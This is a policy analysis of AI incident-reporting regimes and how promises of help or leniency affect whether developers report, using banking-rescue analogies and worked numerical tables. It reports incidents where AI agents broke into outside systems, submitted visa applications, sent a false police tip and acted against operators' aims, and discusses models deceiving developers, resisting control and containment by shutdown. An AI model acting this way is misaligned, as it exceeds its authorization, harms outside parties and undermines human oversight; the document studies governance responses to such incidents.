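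The second treaty gives a country in trouble little extra reason to obey the first. The country must give the warning without knowing whether help will follow. The two duties are also separate, so a state that reports late can ask for help on the same terms as one that reported at once.

### How precise a trigger should be

A precise trigger lets everyone see in advance when help will come, and makes it hard for the rescuer to back out. But the trigger has to be measurable, and the easiest things to measure, such as confirmed deaths, can usually be counted only after the damage is done. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the chance that a formula pays too little, too much or nothing for the actual loss.

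Suppose a rescuer receives 100 warnings, of which 20 turn out to be serious. A rough trigger goes off immediately for 18 of the serious cases, but also for 30 of the others. A strict trigger waits for proof of damage and goes off for all 20 serious cases and no others. In a serious case, immediate help prevents damage worth 6 and late help prevents damage worth 3. The rescuer could also combine the two triggers by sending a small team, at a cost of 0.5, whenever the rough trigger goes off, and full help only if the team confirms that the case is serious.

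| Damage prevented, minus the cost of help | Full help costs 1 per case | Full help costs 2 per case |
|---|---|---|
| Rough trigger, full help at once | 60 | 12 |
| Strict trigger, full help late | 40 | 20 |
| Rough trigger for a small team, then full help if confirmed | 66 | 48 |

When help takes few resources, the rescuer can tolerate false alarms and should act quickly. As help takes more resources, the rescuer has more reason to wait for proof. Sending a small team first does best in both columns, because the rescuer risks little on a false alarm and still reaches most serious cases early. The nuclear treaty includes a modest version of this, in which the IAEA undertakes to provide resources for an initial assessment to any member that asks for help.

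The combined approach's advantage depends on how quickly the team can reach a verdict. If waiting for the verdict delays full help so much that it prevents only 4 of damage per serious case, the combined approach does worse than the strict trigger in both columns. Someone also has to judge whether the team has confirmed the case, which brings back some of the discretion that a precise trigger was meant to remove.

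## What AI incident regimes now promise to those who report

AI incident rules already set triggers and deadlines for reporting, but they offer almost no help to those who report. In December 2026, a company that had lost control of an AI agent might owe a report to the European Union, to California and, if it took the White House at its word, to Washington. None of them had promised to send engineers or money in return.

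| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty for silence | What the reporter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" in the Act. In the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
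| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", mostly one that has already hurt people | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | Exemption from public records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No leniency or help |
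| White House demand, October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | Not stated | Nothing firm |
| US federal guidance, October 2026 | An AI agent breaking its operator's controls unprompted, or nearly doing so | None, because it is voluntary | None | A channel to three agencies |

The EU threatens by far the largest fines. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Code's deadlines bind only companies that choose to follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers must still comply, but by other means.

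### Narrow duties and a broad request

The binding rules mostly apply only after harm has occurred. California's law covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Its category of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The law's only trigger that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois essentially share. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's.

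The EU's definition is wider but harder to apply. Its drafters wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). The European Commission has since said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

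In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch think the Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether even this incident had to be reported, since the attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure.

More time may not settle such questions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the United States still has no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

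The federal guidance has a broader reporting trigger than the binding rules but a narrower one than the White House demand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it in mid-October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the guidance's main category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The guidance also covers near misses, which could reveal a recurring weakness before it does damage.

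Under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. At a small developer, this work could occupy most of the staff who are also trying to contain the incident, and none of the three agencies has promised to lend staff.

So most of the incidents other countries would want to hear about fall outside the rules that allow penalties for not reporting, and are covered only by guidance that carries no penalties.

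### The White House demand

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US State Department on 8 October that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

The next day the White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force President Trump had set up about ten days earlier. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) In a statement, it told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and said the process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

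The demand's legal force is unclear. No federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, and the main federal hacking law applies only to intentional access, which is hard to prove when an AI system acted without instructions. The task force also cited a memorandum that the leading developers signed in September, but its commitments are voluntary. The demand may still have influence, because the government buys a lot from these companies and regulates them in other areas.

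A month earlier, the administration had no public process for reporting some of the incidents it was now demanding to hear about. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration's new AI framework included no way for companies to report real-world incidents that models caused before their release. In October the task force asked Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In mid-November he was still working on the process with the companies.

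Another part of the September agreement may matter more to a company deciding whether to report an incident. Six developers are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, auditors who look for incidents raise the chance that an unreported one is detected. How much they raise it depends on whether they can see internal logs and must tell the government what they find.

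Congress may replace some of this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer could have a federal duty as well as several state ones.

### Where the time went

Three incidents from 2026 have reasonably clear dates. In each, the company that made the model was the one that told the organisation affected.

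| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police about a murder | July | Late September | Early October |

In each case, most of the delay came before the company noticed the incident. Anthropic took about four months to notice the first visa application and roughly two months to notice the police tip, then told those affected within about two weeks. Philadelphia's police complained that detecting and reporting the tip took about two months. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice its incident and another four weeks to report it.

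If California's 15-day limit had applied to all three, OpenAI would have been about ten days late and Anthropic more or less on time. Both companies would have missed New York's 72-hour limit. But each limit starts when the developer discovers the incident, so neither law would have shortened the time before discovery, which was the longer part of the wait.

A deadline that starts at discovery can discourage developers from looking for incidents. Suppose a developer could spend 2 on a monitoring system that would probably find one incident a year, and each report costs it 5 in lawsuits and lost customers. Without the system, it pays nothing unless an outsider notices the incident. The American aviation rule guards against this by counting the deadline from the day a pilot learned or should have learned of a violation. A similar rule for AI would need a standard for how closely a developer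 should watch its agents, which the January control standards might supply.

The Hugging Face case is different because the victim was a technology company with a good chance of noticing the attack itself. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. California officials said it did not meet their state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research centre. OpenAI may have reported mainly because it could not have kept the incident secret for long.

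Google waited longer after one of its Gemini models broke into three companies' systems during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta say the company took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. This is some evidence that fear of exposure speeds up disclosure, but the cases are too few and too different to show by how much.

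### How the companies that reported fared

OpenAI's report to the AI Office led to an investigation, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. The office had judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

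On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. State officials had said that California law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. California might well have sued without OpenAI's disclosure, since the attack had become widely known, but other developers' lawyers will notice that the lawsuit followed a disclosure.

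Anthropic also got little thanks for coming forward. The task force called its model's conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent" and told the company to provide remediation immediately, though it announced no penalty. Anthropic was treated less harshly than South Africa was after reporting Omicron, but in both cases the first public response to the report hurt the reporter.

The problem is that nobody told these companies beforehand how much their reporting would count in their favour. Regulators would learn little from reports if they asked no questions about them, and some of the companies' conduct may deserve punishment. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop the AI Office from investigating what the report describes.

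### Testing the triggers on ten incidents

Other governments will hear about an incident only if somebody decides it is serious enough to pass on. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding this and applied them to ten documented incidents. The criteria include whether AI caused the event, how bad the harm was, whether the harm crossed borders and whether it can be reversed.

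Most of these questions don't apply to some events. Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control all call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a report for even a single case of smallpox.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, meaning that countries must coordinate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage, sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and data poisoning by several AI agents |
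| Alert, meaning that countries should share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and an autonomous agent acting against its operator's aims |
| Discard, meaning that no international response is needed | An alleged ricin plot, military targeting (outside the framework's scope), and a failure to pass on a credible warning |

The test is limited because the same people wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and ten cases can't show how often the criteria would fail. It is more useful for the weaknesses it exposed. Each deepfake alone did moderate harm, so the deepfakes counted as serious only when the team added them together. The Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 an hour at the peak. SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no way of adding up related ones.

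Gomez and colleagues examined the EU and Californian rules for the same weaknesses. A developer may see its model give dangerous help to a user but never learn what the user did next. If the duty to report depends on harm, the developer with the earliest information does not have to share it. Gomez and colleagues prefer rules closer to the EU's for financial firms, which use several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000.

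Some harms involve no single event that could trigger a response. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest tracking the usual rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Offering emergency engineers would help little in these cases.

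The "alert" result matters most for rescue because it is the only part of the framework where a report leads to support for a country's capacity. But the framework is a proposal and doesn't specify who would provide that support.

### Rules in twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments don't host a leading AI developer, but an incident could still reach them. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, provision by provision. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies, codes and similar documents.

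Most of these provisions are in strategy documents, which can't impose fines, so a company that doesn't report presumably faces no legal consequence under them. Even a binding provision may not state one. Existing reporting duties mostly come from older regimes, so they tend to fall on the firms those regimes already supervised. For example, a bank may have to report a faulty model it uses, even though the company that built the model doesn't have to.

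China is not in that sample because it hosts leading developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes how the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines issued that September sort incidents at AI services into ten types and four levels of severity. They also include a "response and rescue" stage, borrowed from China's general law on emergencies, but this stage mostly directs the provider to prepare and act quickly and doesn't promise help to anyone abroad.

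### Protecting the reporter from the report

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI's brief therefore recommends piloting safe harbours, which are promises to spare those who report in good faith some or all penalties.

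The idea is older than the 2026 incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggested a kind of bond that developers would pay on joining and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a wider bargain of immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure.

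How much protection a reporter needs depends on how likely it is to be caught if it stays silent. Suppose an incident has hurt someone who could win 100 in court with good evidence. If the company stays silent, the victim has a one-in-ten chance of learning who was responsible, and then an even chance of proving it, so silence costs the company 5 on average. If the company reports the incident, the victim is certain to learn who was responsible.

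| What the law promises a reporter | Average cost of reporting | Extra penalty for silence needed to make reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the report proves the case nine times in ten | 90 | 850 |
| Courts cannot use the report as evidence | 50 | 450 |
| The company pays a fixed 20 | 20 | 150 |
| Full immunity | 0 | None |

The Code's promise is weaker than the one in the second row, because a plaintiff can still use the facts in a report that is not an admission. Even under the second row's promise, the penalty for silence must be several times the size of the claim to make reporting worthwhile. If 100 stands for $10 million, the penalty would have to be $45 million, far above California's maximum.

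The table also shows the main objection to safe harbours. The more they protect the reporter, the less the victim recovers and the less the developer loses by being careless. A fixed payment is a compromise, and a public fund could cover the rest of the victim's loss, though taxpayers would then bear some of the developer's risk.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) puts more weight on mandatory reporting. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs its US policy work, said after a panel on the 2026 incidents that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with power to investigate, according to LawAI. This is compatible with a safe harbour, since a company could have a duty to report and still get some protection for doing so on time. GovAI's brief recommends both. Under its proposal, mandatory rules would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal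 use, and the serious ones would be investigated independently.

Developers might also exploit the protection by reporting only when discovery was close, as many cartel members do, or by describing a reckless decision as an accident. Limiting the safe harbour to early reports and inadvertent failures, as the aviation programme does, would help, but each exclusion makes developers less sure that they are protected.

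The hardest problem may be that nobody controls all the penalties, which the WHO also faced over Omicron. The White House can't stop California from suing, and neither can stop the EU from imposing fines or a victim from going to court. A safe harbour that covers only one of these might do very little to change a developer's decision about whether to report.

The US government seems to have moved towards leniency in November. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This is weak evidence, because Emergent is a software company and its account relies on one unnamed official and gives inconsistent dates for the meeting. Even if the account is right, the offer resembles American cartel policy before 1993, when prosecutors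 could refuse leniency case by case. Each agency would decide for itself whether to limit liability, and an operator that found an incident in the thirteenth month might get no protection.

### An alert line without terms

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" with China for AI incidents that could affect national security. He had just met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought even this set a precedent other countries might follow.

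Bessent still described the line as a proposal in early October, after the two presidents had met at the White House. In November they met again in Shenzhen, where Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke. China's account said AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement that included this. None of these remarks covered how an alert would work.

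Neither government has publicly said how serious an incident must be before it calls the other, who will answer, whether someone will be on duty at night, or how quickly a reply is due. Nor has either said whether it would respond to a call by offering help, keeping the information confidential, cutting its networks off from the caller's, or exploiting a weakness it has just learned about. The nuclear treaties of 1986 at least settled contact points and confidentiality, though they left every state free to refuse to help.

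This vagueness looks more like a missing policy than a deliberate one. When Corrigan recommended constructive ambiguity, American regulators had money, staff and a long record of rescues, and he wanted them not to say when they would step in. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has claimed to have a team that it would send to the other. The talks are also only a few months old, and proposals for joint emergency help have made little progress elsewhere.

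Some of the silence may be deliberate, since a published threshold could reveal which systems a government is most worried about. The White House also chose to keep its AI framework so confidential that, according to Axios, the companies involved were working largely from memory. The October threat that delays "will not be tolerated" looks like the constructive ambiguity used in emergency rescue, but it leaves the punishment for not reporting vague. It might frighten a cautious company into reporting, but the same statement left it just as unclear how companies that do report would be treated.

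Whether a government left its terms unpublished on purpose or not, an operator can't count on help or leniency. The reason matters to governments, because if the omission wasn't deliberate, publishing terms wouldn't mean giving up a deterrent they had chosen.

The line to Beijing would also depend on a company first reporting the incident to its own government. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which has no announced role in the talks with China. Nobody has said which federal office would decide whether a company's report was serious enough to pass on, or whether the company would know that its report might go to Beijing.

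## Both policies applied to an AI warning regime

There is no AI rescue scheme to study, so the choice between a vague and a fixed promise has to rest on analogy and simple arithmetic. The analogy is mostly to banking, and it fits better in some places than in others.

### What would stand in for solvency, collateral and the penalty rate

For an AI operator, the closest equivalent to solvency is whether it could safely run its system again after the emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar distinction for extreme cases, between incidents in which regaining control of a system is extremely costly and those in which it is impossible. But if rescuers refused to help an operator because its system was beyond repair, outsiders would bear the harm. So this test should determine whether rescuers help restore the system or shut it down, not whether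 they respond. The operator may still go out of business afterwards, just as a bank's owners can lose their entire investment while its depositors get their money.

Good logs and a working off-switch would serve some of the purpose of collateral, because a visiting team could check them much faster than it could judge the operator's whole safety record. An operator could supply sample logs, a list of the companies that host its system, and signed permission to cut the system off in advance, as British banks do when they lodge assets with the Bank of England. Some of this may be easy to get. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other companies signed, commits frontier developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control.

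A rescuer could check a state's readiness in much the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries partly on whether their national computer emergency team belongs to an international network, whether they have an arrangement with another country that explicitly covers AI risks, and whether they have joined multinational exercises with AI scenarios since 2024. Anyone can look up most of this in membership lists and exercise reports. However, these measures mainly show whether a country could work with a visiting team, and they reveal little about how careful its developers are. If rescuers made readiness a condition of help, the worst-prepared states would have little reason to report. Readiness would work better as a way to qualify for faster help.

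Logs can't cover losses, so money paid in advance is closer to real collateral. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for a set of emergency scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger the organisation to act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Organisations could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger occurred. Since government agencies would file plans too, a bond could in principle also hold a rescuer to its promise.

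The penalty rate would become a charge for help, which would ration a small pool of engineers much as Bagehot's high rate rationed gold. But a rescuer of AI operators also wants reports from those who need no help, and charging for reports would discourage them. It makes more sense to charge for help and for delay in asking for it, but not for reporting.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A central bank rescues banks in its own economy. In an AI emergency, rescuers would often be protecting their own people from a system built in another country. This makes a promise of help easier to believe and a threat to refuse help harder to believe, because the rescuers would themselves benefit from helping.

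Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that slow government action may do less damage in AI incidents than in a pandemic or a financial crash, which weakens the case for unconditional public cover. The argument seems right for compensation, which is Tran's subject, because a court or a fund can pay a victim months later. It is much weaker for containment, because an AI agent copying itself onto new machines may do more damage every hour.

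Some rescuers in an AI emergency would be rivals of the country that needed help. Chatham House (2026) argues that geopolitical rivals cannot trust mutual limits on military capabilities, and that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious. Before the November summit, Bessent said the United States and China would keep competing over AI while working together to reduce its risks, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese or American developer would probably disregard a vague offer of help from the other side.

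Accepting help may also expose secrets, because engineers who read a developer's logs might learn how its models work and where they are weak. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that inspections under their proposed treaty could leak sensitive information. Fear of lawsuits adds to the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is evidence from cyber insurance that firms bury technical findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. The rescuer can therefore make disclosure more or less risky through the terms it sets. To reduce the risk, it could let the operator choose a team from a neutral country, or promise to keep the team's findings out of court.

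Some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, in which many AI systems might, for example, compete for resources faster than anyone can step in, from deliberate resistance by a system. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers set up in advance, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system is resisting, people would authorise each step, because the system may adapt to whatever they do. The steps range from isolating a few machines to shutting down networks or power supplies, which would be enormously disruptive. This is a reason to set rules for the early steps in advance and leave the drastic ones to judgement.

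### Who has proposed a joint response

Governments and researchers have proposed several kinds of joint response to AI emergencies, but few of them involve help for the party that reports.

The most forceful proposal would restrict the operator. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It recommends that countries be able to act together quickly against a potentially catastrophic risk by suspending research, halting deployments and restricting the flow of money and technology, on the model of the committee that advises the World Health Organization on health emergencies. The group also wants more technical support for developing countries, but does not tie it to emergencies or reporting. An operator that expected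 a report to trigger these restrictions would have a strong reason not to report.

Other proposals are mostly about warnings. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary cross-border pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses. It would begin with shared incident categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, but nobody set a timetable. Bessent said the new dialogue with China would include setting up the alert line and sharing testing methods.

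The Paris Declaration of 9 November goes slightly further. Nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Japan and Canada, signed it along with nine companies. The United States, China and Google did not sign. The signatories call for rapid alert systems that would let them "formulate collective responses to emerging threats", but they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

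Researchers have proposed help mainly as a reward for joining a treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews suggestions that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of the technology. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition whose members would receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. A reward like this affects reporting only if a state can lose it by hiding an incident.

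Two proposals deal with the emergency itself. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. It adds that institutions can use such tools without waiting for a treaty. Tran points to the IMF and the European Union's system for sharing civil protection teams as precedents for a rapid joint response, but does not propose a specific institution. None of these plans specifies what help an operator would get if it reported an incident today.

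### When an operator reports

Suppose an operator finds that one of its AI agents has caused an incident that no outsider has noticed. The operator can report the incident or try to fix it quietly. The numbers below are invented and measure only the operator's gains and losses.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Cost of disclosure, such as lawsuits, lost customers and exposed secrets | 10 |
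| A | Value of prompt help | 12 |
| z | Odds of getting that help, as the operator sees them | 1 or 0.5 |
| q | Chance that a quiet fix works and nobody finds out | 0.6 |
| X | Extra loss if the concealment comes out | 10 |
| H | Value of late help, which comes anyway once the incident is known | 5 |

Reporting costs the operator K and brings it help worth zA on average. Silence costs it nothing extra if the quiet fix works. If the fix fails, the operator loses X but still receives help worth H, because other countries want the incident stopped. Silence therefore costs (1 − q)(X − H) on average, which is 0.4 × 5, or 2. The operator reports if

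zA + (1 − q)(X − H) ≥ K

If help is certain, the left side is 12 + 2 = 14, which is more than 10, so the operator reports. If the chance of help is one in two, the left side is 6 + 2 = 8, and the operator stays silent. The break-even chance is two in three. A rescuer that planned to help three in four reporters would get reports if operators knew this, but not if they thought the chance was one in two.

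Help is a weaker incentive to report for operators who hardly need it. If prompt help is worth only 3 to a leading developer, the left side is 5 even when help is certain. Legal protection that cut the cost of disclosure from 10 to 5 would then be just enough to bring in a report. Help for the victims can also matter to the developer, because a hospital that recovers quickly will have smaller losses to sue over.

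### Why help that brings in reports weakens caution

Suppose the incident also costs the operator 30 in repairs and lost business, whether or not it reports. Under a rule that promises help, its total cost is 30 + 10 − 12 = 28. Under ambiguity, with even odds of help, it stays silent and its total cost is 30 + 2 = 32. A precaution that cuts the chance of an incident by ten percentage points is therefore worth up to 2.8 to the operator under the rule and 3.2 under ambiguity.

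The rescuer can't easily avoid this. An operator that would otherwise stay silent reports only if reporting leaves it no worse off. Help that persuades it to report therefore usually reduces its loss from an incident, so it gains less by preventing one. The exception is help worth exactly enough to make the operator report. In this example, guaranteed help worth 8 would leave the total at 32 and cause no reliance. But a rescuer can't know an operator's costs that precisely, so it will have to offer more than the minimum to most of those who report.

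Operators come to rely on late help too. If rescuers gave nothing to operators that had hidden an incident, an operator that stayed silent would lose 34, and the precaution would be worth 3.4.

Whether the rule is worth the lost caution depends on how much early warning reduces the damage. A precaution that costs 3 is worth taking if it saves the operator 3.2 but not if it saves 2.8, so the rule would lead the operator to drop it. Suppose the yearly chance of an incident is 10 per cent with the precaution and 20 per cent without it. An incident does 100 of damage to other people if nobody warns them, and 40 if the operator reports at once, including the cost of the help. The expected yearly damage to others is 0.2 × 40 = 8 under the rule and 0.1 × 100 = 10 under ambiguity, so the rule is better for them even though incidents are twice as common. If early warning reduced the damage only to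 60, the rule would cost them 12 and ambiguity would be better.

The choice of policy affects the operator's caution only for precautions that cost between 2.8 and 3.2. The effect could therefore be small, but its size would depend on which precautions developers are close to dropping, which nobody has measured.

### Penalties, charges and waiting

A rescuer can restore some of the operator's caution by raising the penalty for concealment and charging for help. Suppose the operator loses 20 instead of 10 if a hidden incident comes out, so that its total loss from staying silent is now 36.

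| Terms of help | Total cost if it reports | Choice | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and free | 28 | Reports | 2.8 |
| Certain, with a charge of 6 | 34 | Reports | 3.4 |
| Free, and the operator guesses even odds | 34 | Reports | 3.4 |
| Free, and the operator guesses 0.3 | 36.4 | Stays silent | 3.6 |

The charge and the even odds have the same effect, as a charge and a chance of refusal did for the bank owners. But the rescuer sets the charge, while each operator has to guess the odds. Two operators facing the same vague offer might guess 0.5 and 0.3, and only one of them would report.

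These results depend on the operator having a decent chance of being found out. If a quiet fix works 95 per cent of the time, staying silent costs only 30.75. The operator would then refuse help at a charge of 6 unless the penalty for concealment rose from 20 to 85. It would still report if help were free and certain.

A developer is probably most likely to fix a problem quietly when no one else can see what happened. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident. Protected whistleblowers and outside auditors would make it riskier to conceal what happens at stages only the developer can see. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration have committed to secure channels for whistleblowers.

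The operator can also try the quiet fix first and report only if that fails. With a flat charge of 6, this costs 30 + 0.4 × (10 − 12 + 6) = 31.6, which is less than the 34 it would pay by reporting at once. So the charge that restored the operator's caution also gives it a reason to wait. If help is free, waiting costs 29.2 and reporting at once costs 28, so the operator does better to report at once.

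The remedy is a charge that grows with delay. If it rises from 6 to more than 12 by the time the quiet fix has failed, the operator's best choice is to report at once. It must not rise above 17, or an operator that has already waited will do better to keep hiding the incident.

Repullo's objection to penalty rates largely does not apply here. In his model, a penalty rate encourages the bank to gamble because the bank pays it only if the gamble succeeds. An operator that gambles on fixing a problem quietly pays the late charge only if the fix fails, so the charge discourages gambling unless failure would ruin the operator anyway.

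### Three designs

With fixed terms, the rescuer publishes a trigger and gives every reporter the same free help, worth 12 in the example. With open terms, states say only that they will consider helping.

A split design would guarantee a first response and leave further help to the rescuers' discretion. Every operator that reported a listed kind of incident would receive the first response, which might consist of a small team for two weeks, confidentiality while the incident lasted, and a joint request to hosting companies in member states to shut down stray copies of the system. The operator would pay a charge that started low and grew with delay. Financial or larger-scale help would be discretionary.

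No government has proposed this combination. It borrows from the Bank of England's arrangement since 2008, under which the Bank promises help within its published facilities but makes no definite commitment beyond them.

In the table, the firm response is worth 8, the early charge is 2 and the optional help is worth up to 4. The penalty for exposed concealment stays at 20 and the chance of a quiet fix returns to 0.6. Each cell shows what the operator does and the most it would pay for the ten-point precaution.

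| Design | Operator expects none of the optional help | Expects half | Expects all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Reports, 2.8 | Reports, 2.8 | Reports, 2.8 |
| Open terms | Silent, 3.6 | Reports, 3.4 | Reports, 2.8 |
| Split | Reports, 3.4 | Reports, 3.2 | Reports, 3.0 |

Under open terms, whether an operator reports depends on its guess, while under the split even an operator that expects the worst reports, and uncertainty affects only how careful it is. To stop operators from waiting, the charge would have to rise from 2 to between 8 and 13 by the time a quiet fix had failed.

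The split is more fragile than fixed terms when quiet fixes usually work. If they work 95 per cent of the time, only operators that expect most of the optional help will report under the split, while all operators will still report if help is free. A regime with weak detection might therefore have to begin with free help, accept more reliance on it, and introduce the charge as auditing improves.

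Money and the scale of the response are the natural terms to leave open. A promise of money is the most likely to make operators careless, and payment can wait. Nobody can know beforehand how large a response an unprecedented incident will need. Even so, Tran's example of nuclear power suggests that rescuers could publish the order in which parties would pay. Under a 1957 American law, reactor operators had to buy private insurance, and the federal government covered losses beyond that insurance. A similar order for AI would keep the first part of the loss with the industry that caused it.

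The rescuers would also have to agree on who sends what. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which groups stopped investing in prevention when nobody knew where the danger point was, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues that people who are unsure how others will respond expect less from joint action and contribute less themselves. If that also applies to governments, vagueness intended to keep operators careful could leave each rescuer waiting for the others.

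### Trivial reports

Free help invites requests from operators who could manage without it. If every report brought ten engineers, three minor faults could occupy a pool of thirty. Leaving the terms open avoids this because the rescuer can ignore minor cases, but an operator with a serious one can't be sure the rescuer will agree that it's serious.

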